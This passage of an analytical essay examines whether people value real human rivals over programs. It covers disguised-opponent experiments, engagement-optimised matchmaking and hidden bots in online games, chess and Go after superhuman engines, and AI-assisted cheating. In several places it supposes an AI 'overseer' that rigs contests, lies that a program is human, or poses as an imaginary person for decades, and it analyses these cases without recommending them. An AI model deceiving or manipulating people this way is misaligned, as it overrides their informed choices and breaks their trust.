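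Hedges' *g* is the difference between the average scores in two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, with a correction for small samples. If people rate their fun from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a *g* of 0.63 is a gap of just under one point. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen player who faced a human has a higher score than a randomly chosen player who faced a computer 67% of the time, compared with 50% if the opponent made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for *g* runs from 0.32 to 0.94, which corresponds to 59% to 75%.

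The 25 results measure different things. Eleven concern motivation, which includes how engaged players felt, how much they wanted to win and whether they asked for a rematch. Their average is 0.44, or 62% in the random-pair version. The averages are much higher for valence, or how pleasant an experience is (1.09), and for arousal, or how worked up a player gets (1.23). But all six arousal results come from two studies by the same research group, and a racing heart may mean a player is nervous. Motivation is a better guide to whether people want a human opponent.

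The results also vary so much that the average is a poor prediction for any one game. Ito's estimates of the variation imply that a new result could easily fall between about −0.4 and 1.7, where a negative figure means people responded better to the computer. In six of the nine studies, the same people played in both conditions, so Ito had to assume how strongly people's scores in the two conditions were correlated. Depending on that assumption, the average ranges from 0.52 to 0.72. The true average could be lower still, because the search covered only papers in English and journals may be less likely to publish a study that found no difference.

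### The same program under two names

If people have more fun against a person than against a program, it may be because the person played less predictably or was a friend. Eleven of the 20 studies controlled for this by disguising the opponent. In ten of them, everyone played against a computer, but the researchers told some players that it was a person. Any difference between the two conditions therefore came from what the players believed.

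This reasoning doesn't extend to the pooled figure of 0.63, because only ten of the 25 results come from disguised opponents. The other 15, including the five largest, come from three studies in which people played against both a real person and a program, and knew which was which. A comparison of only the motivation results is fairer. The eight from disguised programs have a simple average of 0.31, compared with 0.64 for the three from undisguised opponents. Believing that the opponent is human might therefore account for about half of the human advantage, although three results are too few to be sure.

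Even the 0.31 may not be entirely due to having a rival. In two domino experiments, with results of 0.25 and 0.28, the researchers told players that the computer chose its moves at random. Players can't outthink a random opponent, so they had less reason to try. In a role-playing game where the researchers described the opponent only as a computer, both results were about 0.6.

The table sorts the 20 studies by what differed between the two conditions.

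| Opponent | What players believed | What differed | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program in both conditions | A person in one, a program in the other | Belief | 10 |
| A person in both conditions | A person in one, a program in the other | Belief | 1 |
| A person in one, a program in the other | The truth | Belief and opponent | 9 |
| A person in one, a program in the other | A person in both | Opponent | 0 |

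Only the last kind of study would test what a real opponent adds when players' beliefs about their opponent stay the same. Ito included only studies in which some players knew or thought they were facing a computer, so such experiments may exist outside the review.

In the only study in which a person controlled both opponents, 17 people played a tank shooter game inside a brain scanner, believing that they were sometimes fighting a human and sometimes a computer. Winning activated the brain's reward circuit more than losing did. In two of the areas involved, the dorsal striatum and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the response to winning was stronger when players thought they had beaten a human. Although a program can supply the excitement of a rival, these players got less out of beating a real person when they took him for a machine.

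The brain results need some caution. The activity that correlated with players' ratings of pleasure was in a different area, the ventral striatum. Ito puts the effect on pleasantness in this study at 0.83 and 1.10 on two measures, but both figures are probably too high. They match the result of treating the original paper's standard errors as standard deviations, which with 17 players would make an effect look about four times as large. A 2026 scanning study, *Altered social and cognitive control interactions during decision-making in social anxiety*, found that the caudate, part of the dorsal striatum, responded less strongly to feedback when the competitor was human. Its task was different, so it doesn't refute the tank result, but it makes it harder to claim that human opponents are generally more rewarding to the brain.

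### Rematches in games nobody could win

Yokoi and Nakayachi, two Japanese psychologists, studied what people do after losing to a program that some of them believe is a person. One of their games starts with ten coins in a line, worth 5, 10, 50, 100, 5, 100, 10, 1, 100 and 1 yen. Players take turns removing a coin from either end, and whoever collects more money wins. The program moved first and took the tenth coin. The player then had to take the first or ninth, and either choice uncovered a coin in an even-numbered place. By always taking the coin just uncovered, the program could collect all the coins in even-numbered places, worth 212 yen, and leave the player with 170.

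In 2023, they published three experiments with logic games that the program was bound to win. Among 58 students, 36% wanted to play the AI again and 33% wanted to play the supposed human again. Among 311 Japanese adults, the figures were 34% for the AI and 42% for the supposed human. Among 125 Americans, about half of each group wanted a rematch. Ito converts these results to effect sizes of −0.05, 0.19 and 0.05, none of them clearly different from zero.

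Even these small differences are hard to interpret, because the researchers excluded 477 of the 788 Japanese adults and 375 of the 500 Americans. Some had answered an attention check wrongly or had worked out how to win. Others had been told they were playing a human but guessed that the opponent was a program. Nobody in the AI group could be excluded for that reason, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than what the researchers told them.

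In a 2025 paper, Yokoi and Nakayachi reported two larger experiments, with 1,135 people in all, using games that depended on both ability and luck. This time people were less willing to play the AI again. Ito's figure for the effect is 0.59, which means the odds of wanting a rematch were about three times as high with a supposed human. For example, if 40% of losers would play the AI again, about 66% would play the human again. People expected roughly the same chance of winning against either opponent, so a belief that machines are unbeatable doesn't explain their reluctance. It isn't clear why these games showed an effect that the earlier ones mostly didn't.

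The 2023 experiments also show that a rigged contest can affect a player's opinion of herself. Japanese players blamed their defeat on their own lack of ability more than on luck, effort or the opponent, even though the program was guaranteed to win. The researchers told them the truth afterwards, but an overseer that ran such games permanently might never do so. In the student experiment, the researchers also offered an extra reward for winning, then gave it to everyone as soon as the experiment was over.

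### Beating an opponent who doesn't exist

Someone who wins a match may enjoy her own gain, her opponent's loss, or both. Votinov, Pripfl and colleagues (2015), in *Better you lose than I do*, used a brain scanner to try to separate these two pleasures. They told 69 people that they were competing with another participant to press a button faster. To make this believable, each person first practised against the experimenter, sitting side by side. In some rounds, the faster player gained €3 and the slower one lost nothing. In others, the slower player lost €3 and the faster one gained nothing.

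The opponent was simulated. A program adjusted how long the target stayed on the screen so that everyone won about two-thirds of the rounds. At that rate a player would earn roughly €40, which the researchers really paid, so the stakes were real for the player even though the researchers had largely fixed the score beforehand.

Winning money activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex more, while winning by making the opponent lose money activated areas that people use to think about what others feel or believe. The striatum responded to both kinds of win. Votinov and colleagues suggest that this response may reflect the joy of winning or *Schadenfreude*, pleasure at someone else's misfortune, but they didn't ask players about either feeling. A player who made her opponent lose money also kept €3 that she might have lost, so the response could have reflected relief about her own money.

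If the players' response to their opponent's losses was partly *Schadenfreude*, they felt it even though nobody had suffered those losses, so a simulated opponent might satisfy even Nguyen's martial artist. But everyone in this experiment believed the opponent was human, so it can't show whether players would respond the same way if they knew they were playing a program.

### Runners with somebody to beat

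Laboratory opponents are usually strangers, whether real or not, but in everyday speech a rival is someone with whom you have a history. Gavin Kilduff, a psychologist at New York University, studied rivals of this kind in an amateur running club. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Upside of Rivalry*, he analysed six years of results, covering 82 runners and 112 races. Runners were about 4.92 seconds per kilometre faster when a rival was in the race, which is about 25 seconds over five kilometres.

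Kilduff identified these runners' rivals himself instead of asking them. Science News' *To do your best, find a rival* explains that he scored each pair on how similar they were in age and gender, how often they had raced each other and how close their results had been. Runner's World quotes his response to the possibility that the pairs were training partners who ran together. He says rivals finished an average of 9 seconds per kilometre apart, close enough to notice each other but too far apart to have been running side by side.

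That makes training partners a less likely explanation, but it doesn't prove that rivalry made anyone faster. Evenly matched runners may choose the same races when they are both fit, or prefer the same fast courses. Somebody slightly ahead also shows a runner what pace to keep, and a moving light beside the track could do the same without any rivalry. In a separate survey of 317 people, those who remembered competing against a rival reported more motivation and greater improvement in performance than those who remembered an opponent who wasn't a rival. This fits the idea that rivalry itself matters, although people may remember their most exciting contests as the ones with rivals.

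Kilduff's work is better evidence that rivals affect effort than that people enjoy having them. NYU Stern's *Want to win?* (2014) reports his concern that rivalry could lead people to take risks, or to give up their own gains to limit a rival's. An overseer might encourage rivalries to make runners faster, or break them up to keep people safe. *The Long Shadow of Rivalry*, a later analysis of college basketball and the major US professional leagues, reports that rivalry can also raise performance in subsequent contests.

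Rivals may also care intensely about winning when there is no prize. Kilduff's example is the tennis players Andre Agassi and Pete Sampras, who competed fiercely in charity matches long after they had retired. No money depended on these matches, so the stakes were low on a narrow definition, but a player can't undo a loss to someone he has spent his career trying to beat.

### Believing in a rival and having one

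A player who beats a disguised program may enjoy it as much as one who beats a person, as long as both think they beat a person. An experiment that measures only enjoyment can't detect the value of a difference that the players never notice, so studies that disguise programs as people can't show that a real rival is worth no more than an imaginary one. They do show roughly how much an overseer trying to maximise enjoyment would gain by lying, perhaps 0.3 of a standard deviation in motivation. Some commercial games already present programs as human players.

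Someone who thinks real rivals matter can explain the same results differently. A forged letter from an old friend may please its reader as much as a real one would, but only because she cares about hearing from her friend, and she would feel cheated if she learned the truth. People may likewise enjoy beating a computer they believe is human because they care about beating humans. If so, the lie exploits their desire to beat a human without satisfying it, since they have only beaten a computer.

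People can enjoy something they believe, or half-believe, without wanting it to be true. Horror fans, for example, would be appalled if the murders were real. Players may also prefer human opponents out of habit, because the programs they grew up with were dull. The laboratory studies don't distinguish a preference for real rivals from this kind of enjoyment or from habit, since they mostly ask players how they feel, not what they would choose if they knew all the facts.

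Researchers could test whether people care about having a human opponent by letting them pay to guarantee one, after explaining that the alternative is a program so convincing that they will never know which they had. Someone who pays must want more than the experience, because she expects the experience to be the same either way. Researchers could also tell participants after a win that their opponent was a program, and ask whether the win now means less to them. Votinov and colleagues told their participants the truth after the scan but don't report what the participants thought about it. An overseer that aims to satisfy informed preferences would need results from experiments like these.

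Choices in a short experiment might be a poor guide to what people want from a rivalry that lasts for years. Eleven of the 20 studies used simple games such as dominoes, rock-paper-scissors or dividing small sums of money. Two studies of exercise games ran for longer, and Ito notes that their researchers didn't disguise the opponents because they couldn't have kept up the deception. That difficulty protects players from long deceptions today, but a more capable AI might be able to pose as the same imaginary person for decades.

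The programs in most of these studies were also primitive. Eight studies called the opponent a "computer", and only three called it an "AI". The AI in the experiments with sticks and coins didn't learn and just followed a winning formula. Ito's list of descriptions includes virtual characters, robots and learning algorithms, but no large language model that could talk to a player between games or remember an old defeat. Ito suggests testing how the word "AI" now affects players, since its connotations have changed.

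A better program might engage people without pretending to be human. In *Can Machines Think?*, 20 people played a game in which they could compete or cooperate with a computer, a functional-looking robot, a humanlike robot and a person. Their enjoyment rose in that order, although they played much the same way against all four. But *A multisession evaluation of an adaptive competitive arm rehabilitation game* concludes that a more humanlike program probably couldn't engage patients as well as human opponents did, because players prefer an opponent introduced as human, whatever it really is. Both could be right if a humanlike machine that players know is a machine closes only part of the gap between computer and human opponents.

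## Online matchmaking and contests arranged by software

Companies that run online games arrange contests with software known as *matchmaking*. It mostly decides which players meet, but it sometimes fills a match with programs. These companies arrange contests for far more people, and for much longer, than psychologists who disguise a program as a person. The psychologists usually tell their participants afterwards, but players rarely see how matchmaking works.

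### Looking for an even match

Skill-based matchmaking estimates each player's skill and pairs players of similar ability. The Elo system, which began in chess, gives each player a rating and predicts results from the gap between two ratings. After each game it adjusts both ratings, by more if the result was unexpected. Suppose a rating can move by at most 20 points per game. A player with a 90% chance of winning gains 2 points if she wins and drops 18 if she loses. Nine wins and one loss at those odds leave her rating where it started, so beating weaker players only as often as predicted adds to her wins without raising her rating.

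Activision, the publisher of the military shooter series *Call of Duty*, uses a similar idea for teams. Its *Matchmaking Series* (2024) explains that the software puts a good internet connection and a short wait ahead of skill. It then tries to divide players into teams so that the result is as unpredictable as possible. If twelve exactly average players form two teams, replacing one of them with somebody at the 80th percentile gives that person's team a better than 70% chance of winning. Even if every match were perfectly balanced, about 3% of players who played five would lose them all.

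A match arranged by software is an engineered contest, since a third party sets the difficulty to keep people playing. Players from the weakest tenth finished in the bottom half of a match close to 90% of the time in a *Call of Duty* game whose matchmaking gave skill little weight, and about 75% of the time in a game that gave it more. These players could improve their results without shooting any better, because they were matched with different people.

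### The pairing with the fewest quitters

An even match may not be what keeps people playing. *EOMM* (Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, 2017), a paper written partly at the publisher Electronic Arts, proposes *engagement-optimised matchmaking*, which chooses opponents so that as few players as possible quit. For one popular game, it reports the share of players who stopped playing for a week after a match, grouped by their last three results.

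| Last three results, oldest first | Stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win; draw, loss, win; loss, draw, win; or three draws | 2.6–2.7% |
| Three wins | 3.7% |
| Draw, loss, loss; loss, win, loss; or loss, draw, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Three losses | 5.1% |

Players quit less often after a win that follows two losses than after a third win in a row. If the wins cause this difference, a company can keep more players by arranging more wins for those who have been losing.

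For every possible pair, the software uses the players' ratings to predict the result, and their recent history to predict how likely each is to quit after a win, a loss or a draw. It adds the two players' risks together, then pairs everyone in the queue so that the total risk is as low as possible.

Suppose four people are waiting for a game without draws. Rosa has lost her last two matches, while Sam, Tia and Umar have each won their last two. Rosa has a 50% chance of beating Sam, 70% of beating Tia and 90% of beating Umar. If she wins, her risk is about 2.6% and her opponent's is 4.9%, a total of 7.5%. If she loses, her risk is 5.1% and her opponent's is 3.7%, a total of 8.8%. The other match always adds 8.6%, because one player gets a third straight win and the other loses after two wins.

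| Pairing | Rosa's chance of winning | Total risk of quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa–Sam, Tia–Umar | 50% | 16.75 |
| Rosa–Tia, Sam–Umar | 70% | 16.49 |
| Rosa–Umar, Sam–Tia | 90% | 16.23 |

Skill-based matchmaking would give Rosa an even match with Sam. Engagement-optimised matchmaking instead pairs her with Umar, whom she will probably beat. The company gains only about one extra player for every 200 such groups of four.

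Chen and colleagues' simulated gains are small too. They built a simulation from 36.9 million real matches and counted how many players would play again within eight hours. With 300 people waiting, their method kept an average of 157.50 players per round and skill-based matchmaking kept 156.05, a gain of 0.9%. With 200 waiting, the gain was 0.3%, and with 100, their method did slightly worse. They report the largest gain as 1.1%, for a pool of 400, but their averages for that pool give a gain of 0.9%. They calculate that a gain of 0.7% per round would grow to 15% over 20 rounds.

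The simulation can't show that real players would behave this way. The model that predicted who would quit helped choose the pairings and also decided who quit, so nobody in the simulation could notice the pattern and leave because of it. Chen and colleagues say that a company could make the system target time played or money spent instead of quitting, without changing the rest of it.

### What happened when skill counted for less

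In an early 2024 test, Activision loosened the limits on skill differences in matchmaking for half of the North American players of *Modern Warfare III* without telling them, according to Video Games Chronicle's *Removing skill-based matchmaking leads to a drop in players* (2024). After a month, it sorted players into ten equal groups by skill. In nine groups, fewer players returned within 14 days than in the half with unchanged matchmaking. Only the most skilled tenth returned more often. The drop was modest, a little over one percentage point among weaker and average players, according to CharlieIntel's *Activision explains why skill-based matchmaking remains in Call of Duty*.

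When Activision loosened its limits on skill differences, lopsided matches became more common at every level. The best tenth of players scored more kills per minute, and the weakest 20–30% scored fewer. When it tightened the limits, quitting fell for 90% of players, but the best players did worse, and Activision didn't adopt the change. Strong players enjoy the lopsided matches that weaker players quit. Activision predicts that strong players would eventually suffer too, because each time the weakest players leave, others become the weakest. The test lasted only a month, too short to check that prediction, and the data come from a company defending its own system.

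Many players disliked skill-based matchmaking. Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Is Finally Removing Skill-Based Matchmaking In Black Ops 7* (2025) describes a feeling of "being punished for playing well", since a player who improves meets better opponents and may win no more often than before. The studio Treyarch therefore made loose matchmaking the default in *Black Ops 7*. It labelled most playlists "Open", where skill barely counted, and one "Standard", where it counted a lot, according to Pure Xbox's *Call Of Duty Dev Clarifies Skill-Based Matchmaking Options In Black Ops 7* (2025). Players could see roughly which rule applied and choose between them.

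In July 2026 the company introduced another system, which it said balanced teams better without returning to the tight limits of recent games. PCGamesN's *Modern Warfare 4 reopens the skill-based matchmaking can of worms* reports that the company later said quitting had fallen by 41% for more than half of players. Players disputed some of its other figures, including its claim that waits were shorter. *Modern Warfare 4* then came out with no Open playlists, according to VICE's *Call of Duty Modern Warfare 4 Multiplayer Launches Without Open Matchmaking*. In *Modern Warfare 4-Entwickler hört ausgerechnet beim größten Streitpunkt plötzlich auf zu reden*, Bauer points out that one of the studio's heads had promised in May that everything about matchmaking would soon be transparent, but had nothing new to share after the August beta.

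The new game also breaks up each group of players after a match. The developers say that about half of them leave after the first match anyway, and that starting afresh gets people into a game faster. PCGamesN's writer accepts this but recalls wanting to stay because a satisfying rivalry had built up. Nobody set out to end such rivalries, but the software improves waiting times and connections and doesn't measure rivalry, which is much like the attributes left out of the objective in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

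### Bots with players' names

Umar loses most of his matches with Rosa, so the company pleases her by disappointing him. It could avoid this by matching her with a *bot*, a program that plays in a person's place, because nobody minds when a bot loses.

Before adding bots to *Fortnite*, Epic Games announced in its *Fortnite Matchmaking Update* (2019) that they would "behave similarly to normal players", that players would face fewer bots as their skills improved, and that competitive playlists would have none. Epic didn't say whether it would label the bots, so a beginner knew that some opponents might be bots but not necessarily which ones. In early reactions, some players were aghast and others called the bots a great addition, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Epic to add Fortnite bots* (2019).

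The evidence about *Marvel Rivals*, a six-a-side superhero shooter from the Chinese company NetEase, comes mainly from players. After more than a week of tests, one player reported that two straight defeats in Quickplay, the casual mode, very often led to a match against six bots. PC Gamer's *Evidence mounts that Marvel Rivals stealthily places losing players in bot matches* describes a reporter's own test as Spider-Man, a character he played terribly. He lost three matches to people and won the fourth, in which all six opponents had the restricted profiles the player had described. The four whose levels he could see were at level one. One of these apparent beginners made the expert move of pulling him out of the air in mid-swing, but then barely attacked.

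Robertson's *Marvel Rivals Players Are Furious Over "Deceitful" Attempts* reports that NetEase had neither acknowledged nor denied the bot matches. In an August 2025 video, described in GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals dev denies using EOMM*, the company denied using engagement-optimised matchmaking. The denial may be true even if the players are right about the bots, because software could match people strictly by skill and still send a player on a losing streak to play against programs. But those programs would do for her what Umar does for Rosa, and more reliably.

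Other allegations rest on less evidence. VideoGamer's *Your Marvel Rivals friends are probably bots* describes a player who kept trying to talk to a friend during a match but got no answer. He concluded that a bot was using the name of his friend, who had been offline for months. If he was right, NetEase used a real friendship to make a bot convincing.

Players complained that the bots were too easy, that NetEase disguised them and that beating them meant nothing. Better bots would address the first complaint, but when the bots began to act more like people, players called the change deceitful. Labels would address the second, and many multiplayer games already label their bots, according to Deltia's Gaming's *Marvel Rivals Players Find Out Unique Bot Detection Method*. Labels wouldn't resolve the third, though. PC Gamer's reporter objected to "bogus wins" and wanted at least the core competition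 to be pure.

Some casual players welcomed bots for the shorter waits and easy target practice, according to Gfinity Esports' *When Does Marvel Rivals Put Players in a Bot Lobby?*, which suggests letting people refuse bots if they are willing to wait longer. How long people chose to wait would roughly show how much they want human opponents, although some might wait only to get a harder match, since these bots are so weak.

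NetEase objects when other people arrange the result of a match. In March 2026 it threatened permanent bans for players who took money from a bounty website to lose on purpose to human opponents. It said the practice undermined the integrity of the game, according to GamesRadar+'s *Marvel Rivals dev knows players are getting paid to "deliberately sabotage matches"*. In September, NetEase's *Stricter Penalties for Inactivity, Throwing, and Leaving Matches Early* (2026) justified the penalties on the grounds that leaving burdens teammates who are still trying to win. If the players' account of Quickplay is accurate, someone who leaves a match against six bots may also be abandoning three human teammates who think the match is real.

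### Weight classes and hidden settings

Rosa's match shows that an overseer could arrange contests without replacing any players or fixing any results. Umar is a real rival who wants to win, and he wins one match in ten. The overseer only has to choose who plays whom. It could get Rosa through a whole tournament by matching her with opponents she could probably beat, and their losses would be real.

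The defence of matchmaking is that good contests have always needed some arranging. Boxing separates competitors by weight, and football leagues promote the best teams and relegate the worst. Without such rules, the results of many matches would be obvious in advance. The mathematics is also harmless in itself. Chen and colleagues mention that an earlier researcher used the same kind of pairing algorithm in chess tournaments to follow the tournament's rules as closely as possible.

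A boxer knows the weight limits before she enters, knows they are the same for everyone in her class, and can see what winning it proves. A player whose opponent depends on a secret estimate of her mood doesn't know how she was matched, whether others are matched the same way, or what a win proves. She also can't account for the matching when she judges her wins, unless she has an honest rating like Elo's, which would give her only 2 points for beating a much weaker player like Umar. Many games show casual players their wins but hide their skill estimates.

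Companies have good reason to keep some details of matchmaking secret, because publishing the exact formula would make cheating easier. *Call of Duty* players have tried to get easier matches by killing their own characters to lower their ratings, so Activision looks for measures of skill that are hard to manipulate. A company can still explain what its system is for and what it takes into account without publishing the formula, as Activision did in 2024.

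Telling players how matches are arranged is not enough to make every arrangement acceptable. Activision's *Call of Duty Matchmaking Intel* (2024) argues that weak and average players would avoid a playlist that openly ignored skill, leaving only strong players to face each other. Players who want easy opponents therefore depend on weaker players choosing to join.

Weight classes differ from the arrangement that gave Rosa her win partly because they still work when everyone knows the rules, although boxers may starve themselves to get into a lower one. If a company announced that it gave people on losing streaks weaker opponents, Rosa would have less reason to be proud of beating Umar. Umar would know the rule too, and might log off after two wins in a row.

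## Chess and Go after machines became unbeatable

Unlike Rosa, who might never find out whether she had beaten a person or a bot, chess players usually know which opponents are programs, and they have known for more than twenty years that they can't beat the strongest ones. In 1997 Deep Blue, an IBM computer that calculated 200 million moves a second, defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Its play in the second game surprised Kasparov so much that he accused IBM's team of cheating, a charge he maintained for nearly 20 years, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) recounts that by the early 2000s, top players said they couldn't outplay the best *engines*, or chess programs, on an ordinary PC.

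### More players, the same prize fund

Chess stayed popular after Deep Blue's win, and interest has since grown, according to The Economist. Chess.com, the largest online chess site, had 250 million members in February 2026 and 268.6 million on 4 July, according to International Business Times' *Chess.com Down?*. PocketGamer.biz's *CVC Capital Partners invests in Chess.com to support global growth* (2026) gives the company's claim of 10 million daily users, about 4% of its members at the time, so most accounts are idle on any given day. The site hosts more than 10 million games a day and brings in about $150 million a year, according to Observer's *How Chess.com Co-Founder Danny Rensch Turned a Centuries-Old Game Into a Media* (2026).

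Little of the recent growth in chess is due to engines. International Business Times attributes it to the pandemic, the Netflix series *The Queen's Gambit* and people who stream their games. Deep Blue didn't stop chess from growing, but nobody knows how popular the game would be if no computer had ever beaten a champion.

The 2026 world chess championship match in Geneva has a prize fund of $2.5 million, the same as in 2024, according to The Indian Express' *Gukesh vs Sindarov, World Chess Championship 2026* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Big money for each win, tiebreak tweaks for Ding-Gukesh WC match* (2024) reports that the winner used to take 60% of the fund and the loser 40%. FIDE has since reduced the amount that depends on the result. Gukesh received $200,000 more than Ding in Singapore in 2024, and would have received $500,000 more under the old rule.

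Engines also play championships against each other, at a level no person can reach. Far fewer people follow these, though comparable audience counts are hard to find. Sponsors and film-makers also prefer human players. The software company Salesforce has signed a three-year deal to sponsor FIDE's championship matches, according to National Herald, and two recent documentaries cover a cheating scandal and Carlsen's attempt to launch a league.

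Professional Go players kept playing after machines overtook them. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) uses an archive of high-level games that historians of Go have maintained since 2001. The archive had about 2,350 human games for each year from 1992 to 2015 and about 3,700 for each year from 2016 to mid-2024, though better record-keeping may explain some of the increase. It had only 828 games involving a superhuman program, although such programs can play each other as often as anyone likes.

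### Lee Sedol's complaint

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016. CNN (2019) calls Lee's win the only time anyone has beaten AlphaGo in competition, though Lee thought a bug had probably helped him. He submitted his retirement letter on 19 November 2019. He was 36 and had won 18 international and 32 domestic titles in 24 years, according to American Go E-Journal's *Lee Sedol retirement reported worldwide* (2019). He explained that even if he became number one through frantic efforts, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

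Lee still had human rivals, and no program could enter their tournaments or take his titles. But knowing that AlphaGo existed was enough to stop him believing that the best human player was the best player. Yudkowsky's demand that superintelligences stay off the human playing field wouldn't have helped him, because AlphaGo was already off it.

The gap is also too wide for anyone to hope to close. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, lost 3–0 to a newer version of AlphaGo in 2017. He said that not a single human had touched the edge of the truth of Go. A few months later, AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned entirely by playing against itself, beat that version by 89 games to 11.

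Beheim reports that no human Go player has had an Elo rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. In the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the points. A gap of 1,285 gives the human about one win in 1,600 games, though this estimate is rough because AlphaGo Zero's rating comes from games against other programs. In chess, Gukesh began the Geneva match 72 points below Sindarov, according to The Straits Times' *Focus returns to the board as Gukesh Dommaraju defends chess world title* (2026), which gives him about 40% of the points by the same formula. Alexander's objection that a perfectly predictable result spoils a contest therefore applies to a human's match against AlphaGo Zero, but not to Gukesh's match against Sindarov.

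Lee's retirement doesn't show how common his feeling is. Other players may have given up for the same reason without saying so publicly, and some children may never have started. But Lee reached the top when the best player was still a person. Gukesh and Sindarov are both 20, so neither was alive when Deep Blue won. They pursued the world title even though machines had been stronger than the champion for their entire lives.

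### Better moves in familiar openings

The programs that discouraged Lee seem to have made other players better. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. After superhuman programs appeared, players made better decisions and more often tried moves that nobody had recorded before. Shin and colleagues tested whether players had only memorised the programs' moves and argue that memorisation does not fully explain the change. They say only that the programs may have prompted players to explore.

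Bilalić and colleagues describe two other studies that make that explanation more likely. In one, the quality of Go players' decisions was fairly stable until a free program came out in early 2017, then rose by two percentage points in less than two years. Younger players gained the most. In the other, Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

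Beheim found less change in how games begin. He examined 118,348 human games played since 1600, focusing on the first two moves. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but the yearly rate of change soon returned to its pre-AlphaGo level, and no major new family of openings appeared. Young Japanese professionals had caused a much greater upheaval in the early 1930s, when they had only each other to learn from. The two results are compatible because a player can open in a familiar way and then try something new.

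The evidence from chess is even weaker. Bilalić and colleagues compared more than 11.6 million decisions by elite players with those of strong engines. Play mostly improved steadily over four decades, and the neural-network engines of the late 2010s had no significant effect on the best players. Only the youngest of the top players improved markedly in the late 1990s, when powerful PCs and the internet arrived.

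These findings pose a problem for Simon's view of competition as a mutual quest for excellence, because grandmasters still want to play each other even though they can learn more about their mistakes from an engine. They may want the money and the title, or just to beat somebody, but they can't be playing mainly to learn.

### Keeping engines away from the board

Players prepare with engines but can't use them during the game, while people following from home can. In the ninth game in Geneva, Sindarov's twentieth move was the engine's first choice, but his thirty-second threw away a completely winning position, ETV Bharat reports. Sindarov said he felt that he was winning but couldn't work out how when he was short of time. Because viewers with an engine could see what he was missing and he couldn't, they had a kind of suspense that no audience had before engines.

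The ban on computer help is easy to break, because a player needs only a hint at the right moment. In 2022 Carlsen lost to the American Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis, withdrew from the tournament and accused him of cheating. An investigation by Chess.com concluded that Niemann had "most likely" cheated in more than 100 online games, and the site banned him. But in October, Hudoon (2022) reported in *Chess* that neither Carlsen nor any expert had produced evidence of cheating in face-to-face games. Some tournaments withdrew their invitations to Niemann, and people harassed him online, according to Nair (2025) in *FIDE World Cup 2025*.

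Engines can therefore damage a rivalry even when neither player uses one. A surprisingly good result used to be evidence of talent, but now it can also raise suspicion of cheating. Nair writes that anyone who rises faster than expected attracts suspicion. The Indian grandmaster Arjun Erigaisi, for example, faced accusations from Hikaru Nakamura before becoming established. An innocent player has no obvious way to prove that he found his own moves.

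Organisers responded by searching people more thoroughly. One of them admitted to Hudoon that earlier checks had been "more symbolic than anything". At his next event, in Reykjavik, a doctor inspected selected players' ears for transmitters, and organisers delayed the broadcast by five minutes so that viewers could not help players in time. Plain-clothes security staff also watched the audience for signals.

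At the 2025 chess World Cup in Goa, nine fair-play officers began scanning the hall nearly two hours before play. They checked players on arrival, watched them during the games and counted how often they went to the toilet or drank water. The chief officer said he had caught cheats at earlier events by noticing an unnatural posture at the board.

FIDE promised five or six layers of protection for the Geneva match, including handheld scanners, signal detectors and heat detection, according to Hindustan Times' *In a break from convention, no glass enclosure for D Gukesh-Javokhir Sindarov*. FIDE admitted few spectators to the playing hall and, as Hindustan Times later reported, gave those with VIP passes phones without SIM cards for taking pictures. With these measures, it did not use the kind of glass enclosure used in the 2024 match.

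### Programming contests at home and on site

In competitive programming, contestants write code to solve set problems against the clock, often online from home, where organisers can't search them. In about September 2024, when an OpenAI model had reached a rating of 1800 on the contest site Codeforces, a contestant who blogs as ko_osaga argued that AI wouldn't kill competitive programming because the activity was already useless. The people who set the problems know the answers, so a contestant who finds one contributes nothing new. Suits's utopian scientists are in the same position when they investigate questions whose answers are on file.

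ko_osaga was much more pessimistic about online contests. Some had already closed, contestants at every level had been caught cheating, and AI would make cheating easier still. Even a few cheats can ruin the top of a ranking. Suppose 1,000 people enter and 30 of them, of every ability, secretly use an AI that solves every problem. A middling honest contestant drops about 15 places, because roughly half of the cheats would have beaten her anyway. The best honest contestant drops from first place to thirty-first.

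Organisers could allow AI for everyone, which would be fair, but ko_osaga suspected it wouldn't be much fun. They could also set problems that AI can't yet solve, but those would be too hard for beginners, and the next model might solve them. ko_osaga preferred to ban AI and accept that online ratings would mean less.

The two leading student competitions, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), take place on site, where organisers can enforce a ban on AI help. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that its models had solved all twelve problems from that year's ICPC World Finals, one more than the winning team. The models weren't competing for places, so the students' rankings didn't change. Better models make a ban harder to enforce online, but not in a supervised room.

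One reader of the post asked what would happen to people who are no longer students, since most of their contests are online and the few on-site finals still need a fair way to choose finalists. Another reader thought board games had survived because they had established professional systems, whereas programming contests often depend on companies looking to recruit. If a company can no longer trust the ranking, it has less reason to pay for the contest. People may still enjoy solving the problems, but they will have fewer chances to find out who is best.

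### When the strongest player also runs the hall

Today's chess players compete in a world that still needs human work, and some of them are paid to play. Gukesh won about $1.6 million in prizes in 2024 and about $200,000 in 2025, according to figures in Mint's *D Gukesh's net worth* (2026). His home state's government gave him about $540,000 more for becoming champion. The Straits Times reports that he later fell to 26th in the rankings, which prompted questions about how he was handling the pressure of the title. In a future where AI did all the necessary work, the money would hardly matter, but the ranking still could.

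Most people on Chess.com have no hope of earning a living from chess, so people must have other reasons for wanting to win. They enjoy beating each other even though a machine could beat them all. But they play in their spare time, and many have jobs to do or children to look after when they log off, so it's unclear from their example whether the same games would satisfy people who had nothing else to do.

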